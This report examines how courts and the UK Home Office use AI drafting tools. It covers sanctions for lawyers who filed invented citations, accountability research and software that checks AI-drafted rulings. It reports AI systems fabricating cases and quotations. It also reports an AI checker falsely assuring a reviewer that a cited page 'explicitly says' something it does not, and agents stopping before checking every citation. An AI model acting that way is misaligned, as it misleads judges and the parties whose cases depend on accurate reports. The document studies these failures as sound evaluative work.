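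Open Rights Group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, criticizes the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is unreliable because the number of summaries is not public. It assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases, a figure estimated from the department's average monthly caseload.

The percentage sampled also matters less than it seems to. A random sample of 203 summaries gives a usable estimate of the tool's failure rate whether there are 5,000 summaries or 70,000. But it doesn't protect the people whose summaries weren't sampled, because the caseworker is the only check on those.

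The evidence on how well that check works is thin but discouraging. Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the Home Office produced only 5,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, caseworkers reported fewer than 1% of the roughly 750 faulty ones. Illingworth rightly warns that people underuse voluntary reporting systems, and a caseworker who spots a mistake may just correct for it. The seven reports therefore don't show what share of errors caseworkers catch, but they do show that the department can't rely on staff complaints to learn how often the tool fails.

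A faulty summary does less direct harm than a wrong draft does in Nevada. It leads to a wrong decision only if the omission or error matters to the claim and the caseworker does not correct it from the transcript. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Asylum caseworkers do not have good conditions for careful reading. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK's independent immigration inspector, found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. Managers had focused on productivity and put little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. The department had also recruited staff in a hurry, lowered entry standards and shortened training. These problems predate the summary tool's rollout, but they affect the people who now have to catch its mistakes.

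It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' analysis of official data, which found that the average number of first decisions each month since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. This does not show that AI slowed the work, because many other things could have caused the change, including staffing or the kinds of claims. But the 23-minute saving that caseworkers recorded in the pilot has not led to an obvious improvement in these figures.

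The campaigners say the summary tool runs on GPT-4o, which is old by current standards. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still be necessary to know whether caseworkers notice the ones that remain.

The immigration inspector is considering whether to investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. If specialists again remove the bad summaries before caseworkers see them, those evaluations still won't measure how many errors caseworkers catch.

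## Does personal responsibility, backed by sanctions, make people check?

Nevada's referees and the UK's asylum caseworkers are responsible for the decisions they make with an AI tool's help. If being responsible for a decision makes people check it more carefully, a duty to verify prevents errors as well as settling who is to blame. A few experiments support this idea. Since 2023, courts have also punished lawyers who cite invented cases in their filings, which provides another test of it.

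### Experiments on accountability

Researchers usually make people accountable by telling them that they will have to explain or justify their performance. The most encouraging result comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The same researchers had earlier found that ordering people to check an automated aid made little difference, so expecting to explain a mistake may work better than an instruction to check.

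In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable, though, had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then looked at which pilots felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract describing parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

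That pattern is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. Careful pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checking. The pattern is also hard for a court to apply, because a court that imposes a duty on its judges can't make them feel accountable.

In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but the experiment found no such difference among students whom the researchers held accountable. This is promising for a court with an unreliable tool, but there is little other evidence. Wilkins notes in a university thesis that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and surprisingly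 little involves machines.

The wider research explains why the results vary. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only certain forms of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience must be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and not have revealed its own views. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have already done.

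Tetlock told Beck in an interview for The Atlantic that accountability nearly always influences decisions, "but it's not always good." The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) concludes that organizations should test any new accountability system in controlled trials before relying on it. No court seems to have tested a duty to verify this way.

Lerner and Tetlock also favored judging people on how they reach decisions rather than on the results. Later evidence is less clear. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those held accountable for accuracy outperformed those held accountable for reasoning well. But unlike a forecaster, who eventually learns the outcome, an adjudicator who signs a faulty draft may never find out it was wrong.

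### From fines to removal

American lawyers already have the kind of duty that courts now place on judges. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that existing law supports its legal arguments. In 1989 the Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Judges can punish a breach, but only as far as necessary to deter others.

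The best-known AI case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers, who had at first defended the cases as real, had to pay $5,000. Several American courts later fined lawyers who promptly admitted their mistakes $500 to $3,000.

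In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* that such fines were not working. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prisons. His lawyers reported five false citations in two routine motions from the other side. Three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, confirmed that the citations came from ChatGPT.

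Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the authorities that license lawyers. She also ordered them to give a copy of the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm.

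Her inference is weak because judges see only the lawyers whom the threat of a fine failed to deter. Those who check their citations because they fear a fine never appear in a sanctions order. Fines could deter nearly everyone and still leave a long list of cases. Her inference is stronger for the three lawyers in front of her, who had repeated warnings, a firm policy and good research databases, and must have known that the consequences could be serious.

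Later penalties did not rise steadily. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, one federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over three faulty filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A Delaware judge imposed a $2,500 penalty in 2026. Lawyers would have had little basis for predicting the penalty for an unchecked citation.

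In its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025, England's High Court warned lawyers that misusing AI could lead to penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, as the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has had two known failures since then. In February 2026 it admitted that one of its lawyers had cited nonexistent cases in an extradition matter. On April 21, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026).

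The boy's lawyers discovered the error after the CPS gave them the record in October. The prosecutor explained that she had meant a different case, decided 15 years earlier. Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. According to the Guardian, the citation appears to have come from an AI-generated answer in an internet search.

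Of the sanctions cases, this one is closest to an adjudicator's work, because a public official was making a written decision about someone else's future. The High Court had issued its warning ten months earlier, and the CPS's own rules required a person to check AI output. The warning, the rules and the superior's confirmation all failed to stop the citation. The boy's lawyers found it only because he was challenging the decision in court.

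### Corrections that were still wrong

Two cases from 2026 suggest that people may not check AI output properly even just after being caught out, when they should be at their most careful.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the law. The next day, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using an AI tool without verifying its citations and filed a correction. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

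The cited cases were real, so the corrected brief would have passed a check that the cases exist, but not a check that they support the argument. Deleting punctuation was much quicker than rewriting the argument to match the decisions.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led some of its training, so lack of training was not the problem. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not check them himself before filing. In a July letter to the parties in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered him to pay the $2,500 personally. She saw no point in sending him to an AI ethics course, since he had already completed several.

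More went wrong in a Nevada case, where a woman was suing local brothels with help from an outside lawyer who used AI and lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. The brothels' side pointed out false citations in one of her motions. The reply contained misquotations, which the brothels' side also pointed out. About a month later, the woman's lawyers filed an amended motion that still cited one nonexistent case and another that does not address the point.

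Masnick's *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on Techdirt, quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's account of how this happened. Both the outside lawyer and one of the group's lawyers told him that the group was supposed to double-check the citations. Six of the group's lawyers were on the case, and they had reviewed a draft of the reply without reading the opponents' brief it answered.

### Why a penalty may not reach the person who signs

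Lijo's search model shows what a sanction can do in theory. In the earlier example, a reviewer who counted only 60 minutes of their own time for each missed error had no reason to check a tool that was wrong in fewer than 10% of drafts. Suppose that reviewer is a lawyer who values an hour at $300. A $5,000 fine is then worth 1,000 minutes of work, but the lawyer pays it only if the court notices the error. These are the error rates above which checking would pay:

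| Penalty for a missed error | Chance that the court notices | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| $5,000 | 1 in 10 | 3.3% |
| $5,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.9% |
| $50,000, from losing a client | 1 in 10 | 0.5% |

The fine and the chance of detection in the table are invented, but the table supports part of Manasco's argument, since removal from a case may cost a lawyer far more than a fine. It also shows that a court can get much the same effect by catching more errors as by punishing them more severely.

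All of this assumes that the person signing suspects an error, and the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* did not. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to drafts his colleague William Cranford had written. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the team, replied to one draft within about 15 minutes, after looking mainly at the facts and headings. He saw no need for a detailed review because Reeves had already done one.

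Lunsford said this was the only time in more than ten years of working together that Reeves had added a citation without validating it. Manasco pointed out that Lunsford had described no way of knowing that. But if he believed it, he would have put the error rate close to zero, below every threshold in the table. A heavier penalty does not make people check if they think there is nothing to find. The requirement to send the order to every lawyer at the firm might do more, because they would learn from it that a trusted colleague's citations can be false.

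Butler Snow's own investigation shows how long a missing check can go unnoticed. It hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, where 28 lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases that members of the team had worked on. They found no other invented citations and no real sources cited for unrelated points. The team's habit of trusting one another's citations had apparently done no visible harm for years because the citations came from real research, but it became dangerous once one member used a tool that could invent them.

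Severe penalties can also encourage people to hide what happened. The US Justice Department's misconduct office investigated a government lawyer who had filed invented quotations. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court, as Brinsa recounts. Lerner and Tetlock describe this defensive reaction. Hiding the use of AI is especially harmful because a court that doesn't know an error came from AI can't look for others like it.

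### What the number of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used record of AI errors in court filings. By November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Bloomberg Law reported an earlier count of 712 cases, about 90% of which were decided in 2025.

Most cases involve people without lawyers. The legal software company Vaquill counted the US entries on October 12, 2026, and found that 587 out of 1,492, or 39%, named a lawyer. Nearly all the rest involved people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the first 100 entries on his separate UK list to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The total number of cases is therefore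 a poor measure of whether sanctions deter lawyers, since most of the people involved have no law license to lose.

The count for lawyers alone has also grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court cited Charlotin's figure of 239 US cases involving lawyers. Vaquill's figure eight months later was more than twice as high, though the two counts may define such cases differently.

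It is tempting to conclude that sanctions have failed, but the count depends on much more than how carefully lawyers check. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. An error that nobody noticed is not in the database, and neither is one that a judge noticed and ignored. The number of recorded cases is therefore

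N × p × m × d

where N is the number of filings written with AI, p is the share of drafts with a false citation, m is the share of those that the signer misses, and d is the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and writes about. The threat of a sanction is meant to reduce m. An invented example shows how far the count can stray from it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
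| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Drafts with a false citation | 5,000 (5%) | 20,000 (5%) | 6,000 (1%) |
| Missed by the signer | 2,000 (40%) | 4,000 (20%) | 2,400 (40%) |
| Recorded by a court | 500 (25%) | 2,000 (50%) | 1,200 (50%) |

In year 2, the share of errors that signers miss halves, but the count quadruples because more people use AI and courts have learned to look for its mistakes. In year 3, signers go back to their old habits, but the count falls because the tools have improved.

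Both halves of the example resemble real trends. AI use has grown. Hicks reports that 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said in a 2026 survey that they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opponents have almost certainly become better at spotting invented cases too, now that they know to look.

New cases have declined since the start of 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, so the decline, like the earlier increase, doesn't prove whether sanctions work. He also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered."

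We don't know how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors. Stanford researchers have taken a first step toward finding out by examining 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. More than a third of the civil suits filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. But data on AI use doesn't show how many people check the AI's work.

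A better study would take a random sample of filings and check every citation, as Morgan Lewis did, before and after a court toughened its penalties. It would also need to do the same in a similar court that had not changed its penalties, because AI tools would be improving in both. If 1% of filings contained a false citation and the penalties halved that rate, the study would need about 4,700 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At seven citations per filing, as in the Morgan Lewis review, that is about 66,000 citations for one court.

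Even this study would measure only the escape rate. To tell whether lawyers had become better at checking, researchers would also need the original drafts, to see which errors lawyers had removed. Lawyers rarely share such drafts, but a court could keep its own judges' AI drafts and compare them with the signed orders.

### Do adjudicators feel the same pressure?

An adjudicator who signs a faulty order faces an appeal, a reversal or a misconduct complaint rather than a fine. These consequences can matter a great deal to someone who cares about their reputation, and in some ways they fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than fines do. Judges know before they decide that a higher court may examine their reasons. That court is well informed, is entitled to ask for those reasons, and usually has not said how it would decide the case.

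In a busy court, this pressure weakens. Judges give only brief reasons for many rulings, and most people who lose don't appeal. Appeals can take years, as they do at the Board of Immigration Appeals. By then the judge may have decided thousands of other cases and will learn little from the result.

Errors by lawyers are also easier to detect. In the Alabama, Delaware and Nevada cases, the false citations were found by the other side, which had the skill and a strong reason to look. If the losing party has no lawyer, nobody does the same check on a judge's order. This makes d smaller in the formula, so even a severe penalty would add little to the judge's expected loss from missing an error.

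Adjudicators are also accountable for speed, often more visibly than for accuracy. Their managers can count closed cases every month, but learn about a wrong citation only if somebody complains. When the two demands conflict, adjudicators will probably favor speed because it is measured. An overworked lawyer can turn down a client, or file late and accept the consequences, but an immigration judge cannot refuse the next case on the list.

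The experience of lawyers therefore applies only partly to adjudicators. Cranford shows that a person can fully understand the duty, have the time and databases to fulfill it, and still sign without checking. An adjudicator with an hour and a half per case is unlikely to do better merely because the duty is personal. But no study here measures whether the risk of reversal makes adjudicators check AI drafts more carefully.

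### Blame without control

Punishing an adjudicator for an error they could not realistically have found looks unfair as well as ineffective. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this problem in automated systems, where a human operator with little control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organization behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

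A judge who hears a hundred cases in a morning could easily end up in that position. Court administrators choose the AI tool and decide how many cases are on the list, and the vendor decides when to change the model. The judge controls only the last two minutes of each case but signs the order. If the order is wrong, the administrators can point out that their policy required thorough review.

Institutions already defend themselves this way. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that, after the extradition case, the CPS told the court that AI may have produced the false citations but "the operative cause was human error", meaning the failure to verify them. In Alabama and Delaware, the judges released the law firms from sanctions largely because the firms had warned and trained their staff. That may be fair to firms that did what they could, but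 it also gives organizations a reason to write a policy whether or not anyone follows it.

The lawyers fit Elish's description of a crumple zone poorly, because they had the control that people in that position lack. Reeves chose to use ChatGPT against his firm's rules, and Manasco found that even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the problem. Elish's argument applies much more strongly to an adjudicator who never chose the tool and has no time to check its output.

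The usual reply is that nobody is accountable unless a named person is responsible. A court cannot reprimand a language model, and a vendor can blame the user. The tenant in the eviction case also needs the ruling withdrawn, and only the judge has the authority to do that.

Courts can accept Elish's objection and still name the signer, because responsibility can extend to several people. In the Nevada case, the plaintiff's side asked Judge Gordon to sanction only the outside lawyer who had used AI, and that lawyer agreed. Gordon refused and ordered both the lawyer's firm and the campaign group to pay the other side's legal fees, because the group's lawyers also had a chance to catch the errors. By the same logic, a court could hold the judge responsible for the ruling and a named administrator responsible for giving the judge enough time to check it.

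## Can software do part of the checking?

A court that holds judges responsible for AI drafts can still use software to do some of the checking, but how much depends on the kind of error. A simple program can check whether a cited case exists. Deciding whether the case supports a particular sentence requires understanding both, and noticing that the draft omits a fact requires knowing the case file.

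### Looking up a citation

An American case citation shows where a decision is printed. In "576 U.S. 644", 576 is the volume, "U.S." is the series of books that prints Supreme Court decisions, and 644 is the page where the case begins. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that checks such citations against CourtListener, the nonprofit's free database, which contains about 18 million of them.

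The program scans a text for anything that looks like a citation. It standardizes the abbreviation, so that "US" becomes "U.S.", and searches for the volume, series and page. For each citation, it reports whether it found one match, several or none, or whether the series does not exist, as in "33 Umbrella 422". When it finds a case, it returns the case's name.

The name matters because an invented citation can land on a real page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at 995 F.2d 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

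The service can look up as many as 60 citations a minute. An immigration judge averages 1,293 cases a year, so at four citations per draft, looking up a year's citations would take about 86 minutes at that rate.

It would also find errors. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for legal documents. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a four-citation draft by GPT-5.1 has a 24% chance of at least one error. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and products that retrieve real cases before writing should make fewer errors.

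A "not found" result does not prove that a case is fictitious. Many decisions do not appear in the printed series, so lawyers cite them by a number from a commercial database such as Westlaw. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test in which a lookup tool gave the same message for real Westlaw-only cases as for invented ones. The tool also rejected a real case because the brief had abbreviated "United States Department of Justice".

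A court that subscribes to Westlaw can resolve these doubts, but the tenant in the eviction case probably can't. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* suggests that Westlaw let anyone verify its citation numbers, or that courts require lawyers to file copies of the unpublished cases they cite.

Free Law Project's service does not cover statutes or law journals. More importantly, a lookup only confirms that a case exists, so it does not detect when a draft cites the wrong page or misdescribes the ruling.

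A citation lookup would probably have flagged at least one citation in six of the seven faulty orders described earlier, if it used an Indian database for the two Indian orders. It would have found little wrong with Judge Neals's opinion, because the cases that the opinion misdescribed were real. It would also have missed the nonexistent sworn statements in Judge Wingate's order.

### Who should run the lookup?

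The person drafting a document can run the software check. According to O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, Anthropic's AI can now search CourtListener's database, so the tool that writes a draft can also check its citations. But this protects the court only if the drafter asks for the check and reports the result.

The adjudicator's office can also use software to check. Judge Allison Goddard and her clerks use AI to look for invented cases before her orders go out, the ABA Journal reports, though it gives no figure for how many they have found. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Riverside County's court is testing it too. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to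 Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the tool compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites. This description of the tool's purpose does not establish how often it is right.

The court's filing system may be the best place to run a citation lookup. Neals and Wingate both had citation-checking software, but their drafts went out before anyone used it. A system that blocked each order until the lookup had run would be harder to bypass. It would also cover orders that lawyers write for judges, such as the one in the Georgia divorce case.

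National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes something similar for lawyers' filings. Litigants would file a copy of every case they cite, and the filing system would check the citations against those copies. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. Any such system would have to let a person approve citations it could not find. Otherwise, it would block orders that cite real but unpublished cases.

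Outsiders can check orders after publication. In August 2026, an organization that had audited decisions of Canada's Federal Court reported dozens of inaccurate citations, and the chief justice said the court would review them (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). Some inaccurate citations are ordinary typing errors. Liu and colleagues' AI checker found more than ten mistakes in briefs from before 2022, including a case cited to volume 216 instead of 276.

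### Does the source support the claim?

Software can also do part of the support check. If a draft attributes a quotation to a case, a program can search that case's opinion for the quoted words. Such a search would have exposed the five false quotations in Neals's opinion.

Paraphrases are harder for software to check. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 AI model configurations passages from real court opinions and briefs, along with the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the claim. Verma had altered some of the citations. The models caught 93% to 100% of the easiest alterations, which replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. The hardest alterations kept the right case but changed the cited page to one that did not support the claim. The models caught 37% to 61% of these in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

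Verma also tried a stricter instruction that told the models to look for the quoted words and the specific claim on the cited page. The table shows the results for four of the configurations on court opinions. The last column gives each checker's sensitivity (d′), calculated from Verma's rates.

| Model and instruction | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
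| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict | 67.7% | 13.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, standard | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict | 73.2% | 19.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 77.5% | 49.3% | 0.8 |

With the standard instruction, the three newer models were about equally good at telling bad citations from good ones. They caught different shares of the bad citations mainly because some flagged citations more readily than others. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also flagged a third of the valid citations. The strict instruction made the models slightly better at telling bad citations from good ones, but it mainly made them more likely to flag any citation.

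These rates are good enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the strict instruction, the software would flag 34 of them and about 130 valid ones. A reviewer who opened only the flagged citations would do 164 checks instead of 1,000, but would miss the other 16 errors, however careful those checks were. If only 10 citations were wrong, about 19 in 20 flags would be false alarms, and the reviewer might well start ignoring them.

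Verma's examination of GPT-5's mistakes suggests that the model was matching topics. In one example, a brief quoted a rule about judging statements in context, but the cited page discussed competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something it does not. About two-thirds of the missed errors Verma examined came with a similar false assurance. A judge who read only the explanation would be misled, though the problem would probably be obvious from the cited page.

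A simple text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A court should therefore run the mechanical checks first and use AI for what they can't settle.

Liu and colleagues tested AI agents that had to find the sources themselves. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added AI-written summaries of what courts had held. A GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed rulings and 53% of wrong page numbers, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a known error. For an agent using the newer Claude Opus 4.8, that figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations contained an error, probably more than in most court drafts, so a court would probably see a higher proportion of false alarms.

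The wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free databases often lack the official ones. Better access would help, but Verma's models still missed many of the errors even when given the text of the cited page.

Both tests have limits. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample of Verma's citations agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent misses may have been reasonable. A wrong page number is less serious than a misdescribed ruling, because another page of the same case may support the claim. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

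### Can one AI check another?

A second AI that hallucinates can still remove errors made by the first, as long as it does not miss those same errors. Langham, however, considers it irrational to have one AI check another when both hallucinate.

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 contain an error, and a second AI checking them misses 20% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 200 faulty drafts remain. But suppose half of the errors come from a weakness the two AIs share, such as accepting any source on the right topic. If the second AI misses 90% of those 500 and 20% of the others, 550 faulty drafts remain.

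Even with correlated errors, the second AI has removed nearly half of the faulty drafts. Whether the parties are better off depends on what the human reviewer does next. Suppose the reviewer normally catches 60% of errors, but only 10% when told that software has checked the draft.

| | Faulty drafts before human review | Escape if the reviewer catches 60% | Escape if the reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
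| No second AI | 1,000 | 400 | – |
| Second AI, independent errors | 200 | 80 | 180 |
| Second AI, correlated errors | 550 | 220 | 495 |

If the AIs share a weakness and the reviewer relaxes, the court misses more errors than if it had not bought the second AI. The numbers are invented, and Verma did not measure whether different models miss the same citations. But every model in that test was much worse at catching wrong pages than wrong cases, so a court can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

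A database lookup avoids the problem because it does not predict text. Every language model may rate an invented case as plausible, but the case still won't be in a database of decisions courts have issued. The lookup makes mistakes too, but their causes, such as gaps in coverage, have little to do with why an AI invents a case.

This advantage weakens if an AI runs the lookup and interprets the result. When Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent missed invented citations, wrong case names or altered quotations, 37% of the misses occurred because it reached its 30-step limit. Another 31% came from lapses such as finishing before it had checked every citation, whereas an ordinary program goes through the whole list. Agents can also mistake a gap in the database for a citation error. When valid citations were missing from CourtListener, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors,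 compared with 25% for GPT-5.

Judges should therefore see the lookup result separately from any AI opinion. One commercial checker, RealityCheck, already runs its database check without AI and adds AI analysis as a second layer, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026).

### Drafts that show their sources

Software can also make a person's own checking faster. A draft can link each legal claim to the passage that supports it and each factual finding to a page of the record. A judge who reads that the tenant received the court papers in March could then open the process server's statement and find the date listed as May. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, who uses AI to search long case records, told the ABA Journal that it saves time because the results cite the record. Some UK asylum caseworkers, however, saved little time because their summaries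 had no such references.

Links could save a lot of checking time. In Lijo's search model, if they cut the average time to find an error from 20 minutes to 5, the checking time needed for a 1% escape rate falls from 46 minutes to 11.5.

A link is not enough to ensure that a quotation is accurate, because an AI that writes it out from memory may change the words. In a safer design, the AI points to a passage and ordinary software copies the exact text from the original document into the draft. The quotation will then be accurate, but the AI may still have chosen a passage that does not support the claim.

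Links might also make people trust a draft more without opening the sources. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues cite evidence that some explanations of an AI's reasoning make people rely more on its wrong answers. They argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. A link makes that possible, but a busy judge may be reassured just by seeing one beside every sentence. A court could test this by recording how often judges open the links and whether they notice a few planted ones that lead to the wrong page.

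Even a judge who opened every link would not find the tenant's hospital letter, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link.

### Flagging defects instead of drafting rulings

Some software helps check a ruling but doesn't write it. The Social Security Administration's Insight software flags likely defects in draft decisions. A useful flag might point out that a draft describes a claimant as unable to stand for long but suggests a job that involves standing all day. The judge can then fix the problem before signing.

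People using any tool of this kind may stop looking for problems it does not flag, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulator.

Worledge and colleagues at Stanford built a tool for default judgments, which a court can enter when the person being sued does not respond. In California, companies that buy old debts must meet about a dozen legal requirements to win this way. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review as many as 30,000 such requests a year, with a few minutes for each.

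Mistakes are common even without AI. The researchers audited 100 default judgments that one California court had granted to debt buyers. Four had defects serious enough that the debt buyer should not have won, such as a debt that was too old. Another four should have led to smaller awards, and 37 needed corrections before judgment.

The tool examines the case file, which averages about 55 pages, one requirement at a time. It retrieves relevant pages and selects quotations and tables. Software then looks for each selection in the original file and discards any it can't find. The AI writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages. The reviewer decides whether the requirement is met.

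In a trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. The counts of defects and false alarms below combine the study's rounded results for seven groups of requirements.

| 217 case reviews in each group | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on requirements that were correct | 88% | 93% |
| Defects caught, out of 105 | 81 | 87 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | about 154 | about 84 |
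| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 36 seconds |

The students with the tool caught slightly more defects and raised far fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling faulty requests from sound ones. A general warning to be careful seldom achieves this. The gains varied by type of defect. Students with the tool caught 18 of 19 mismatches between the original complaint and the final request, compared with 11 for students without it, but they caught slightly fewer of the defects in debtors' addresses.

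The tool on its own was also right about 93% of the time, so the students added little to its average accuracy. But they did better than the tool on several requirements, which suggests they were not simply accepting its recommendations.

At 36 seconds each, seven decisions take about 4.2 minutes. Staff at this court may have only about four minutes per case, so a full review with the tool would nearly fit at the students' pace. Experienced staff may work faster. They may also gain more from the tool, because the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which probably helped the group without the tool.

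The trial lasted four hours, too short to show whether people would become careless with the tool over months. No group used the tool without the links, so the trial can't separate the effect of the links from that of the recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court before deploying the tool permanently.

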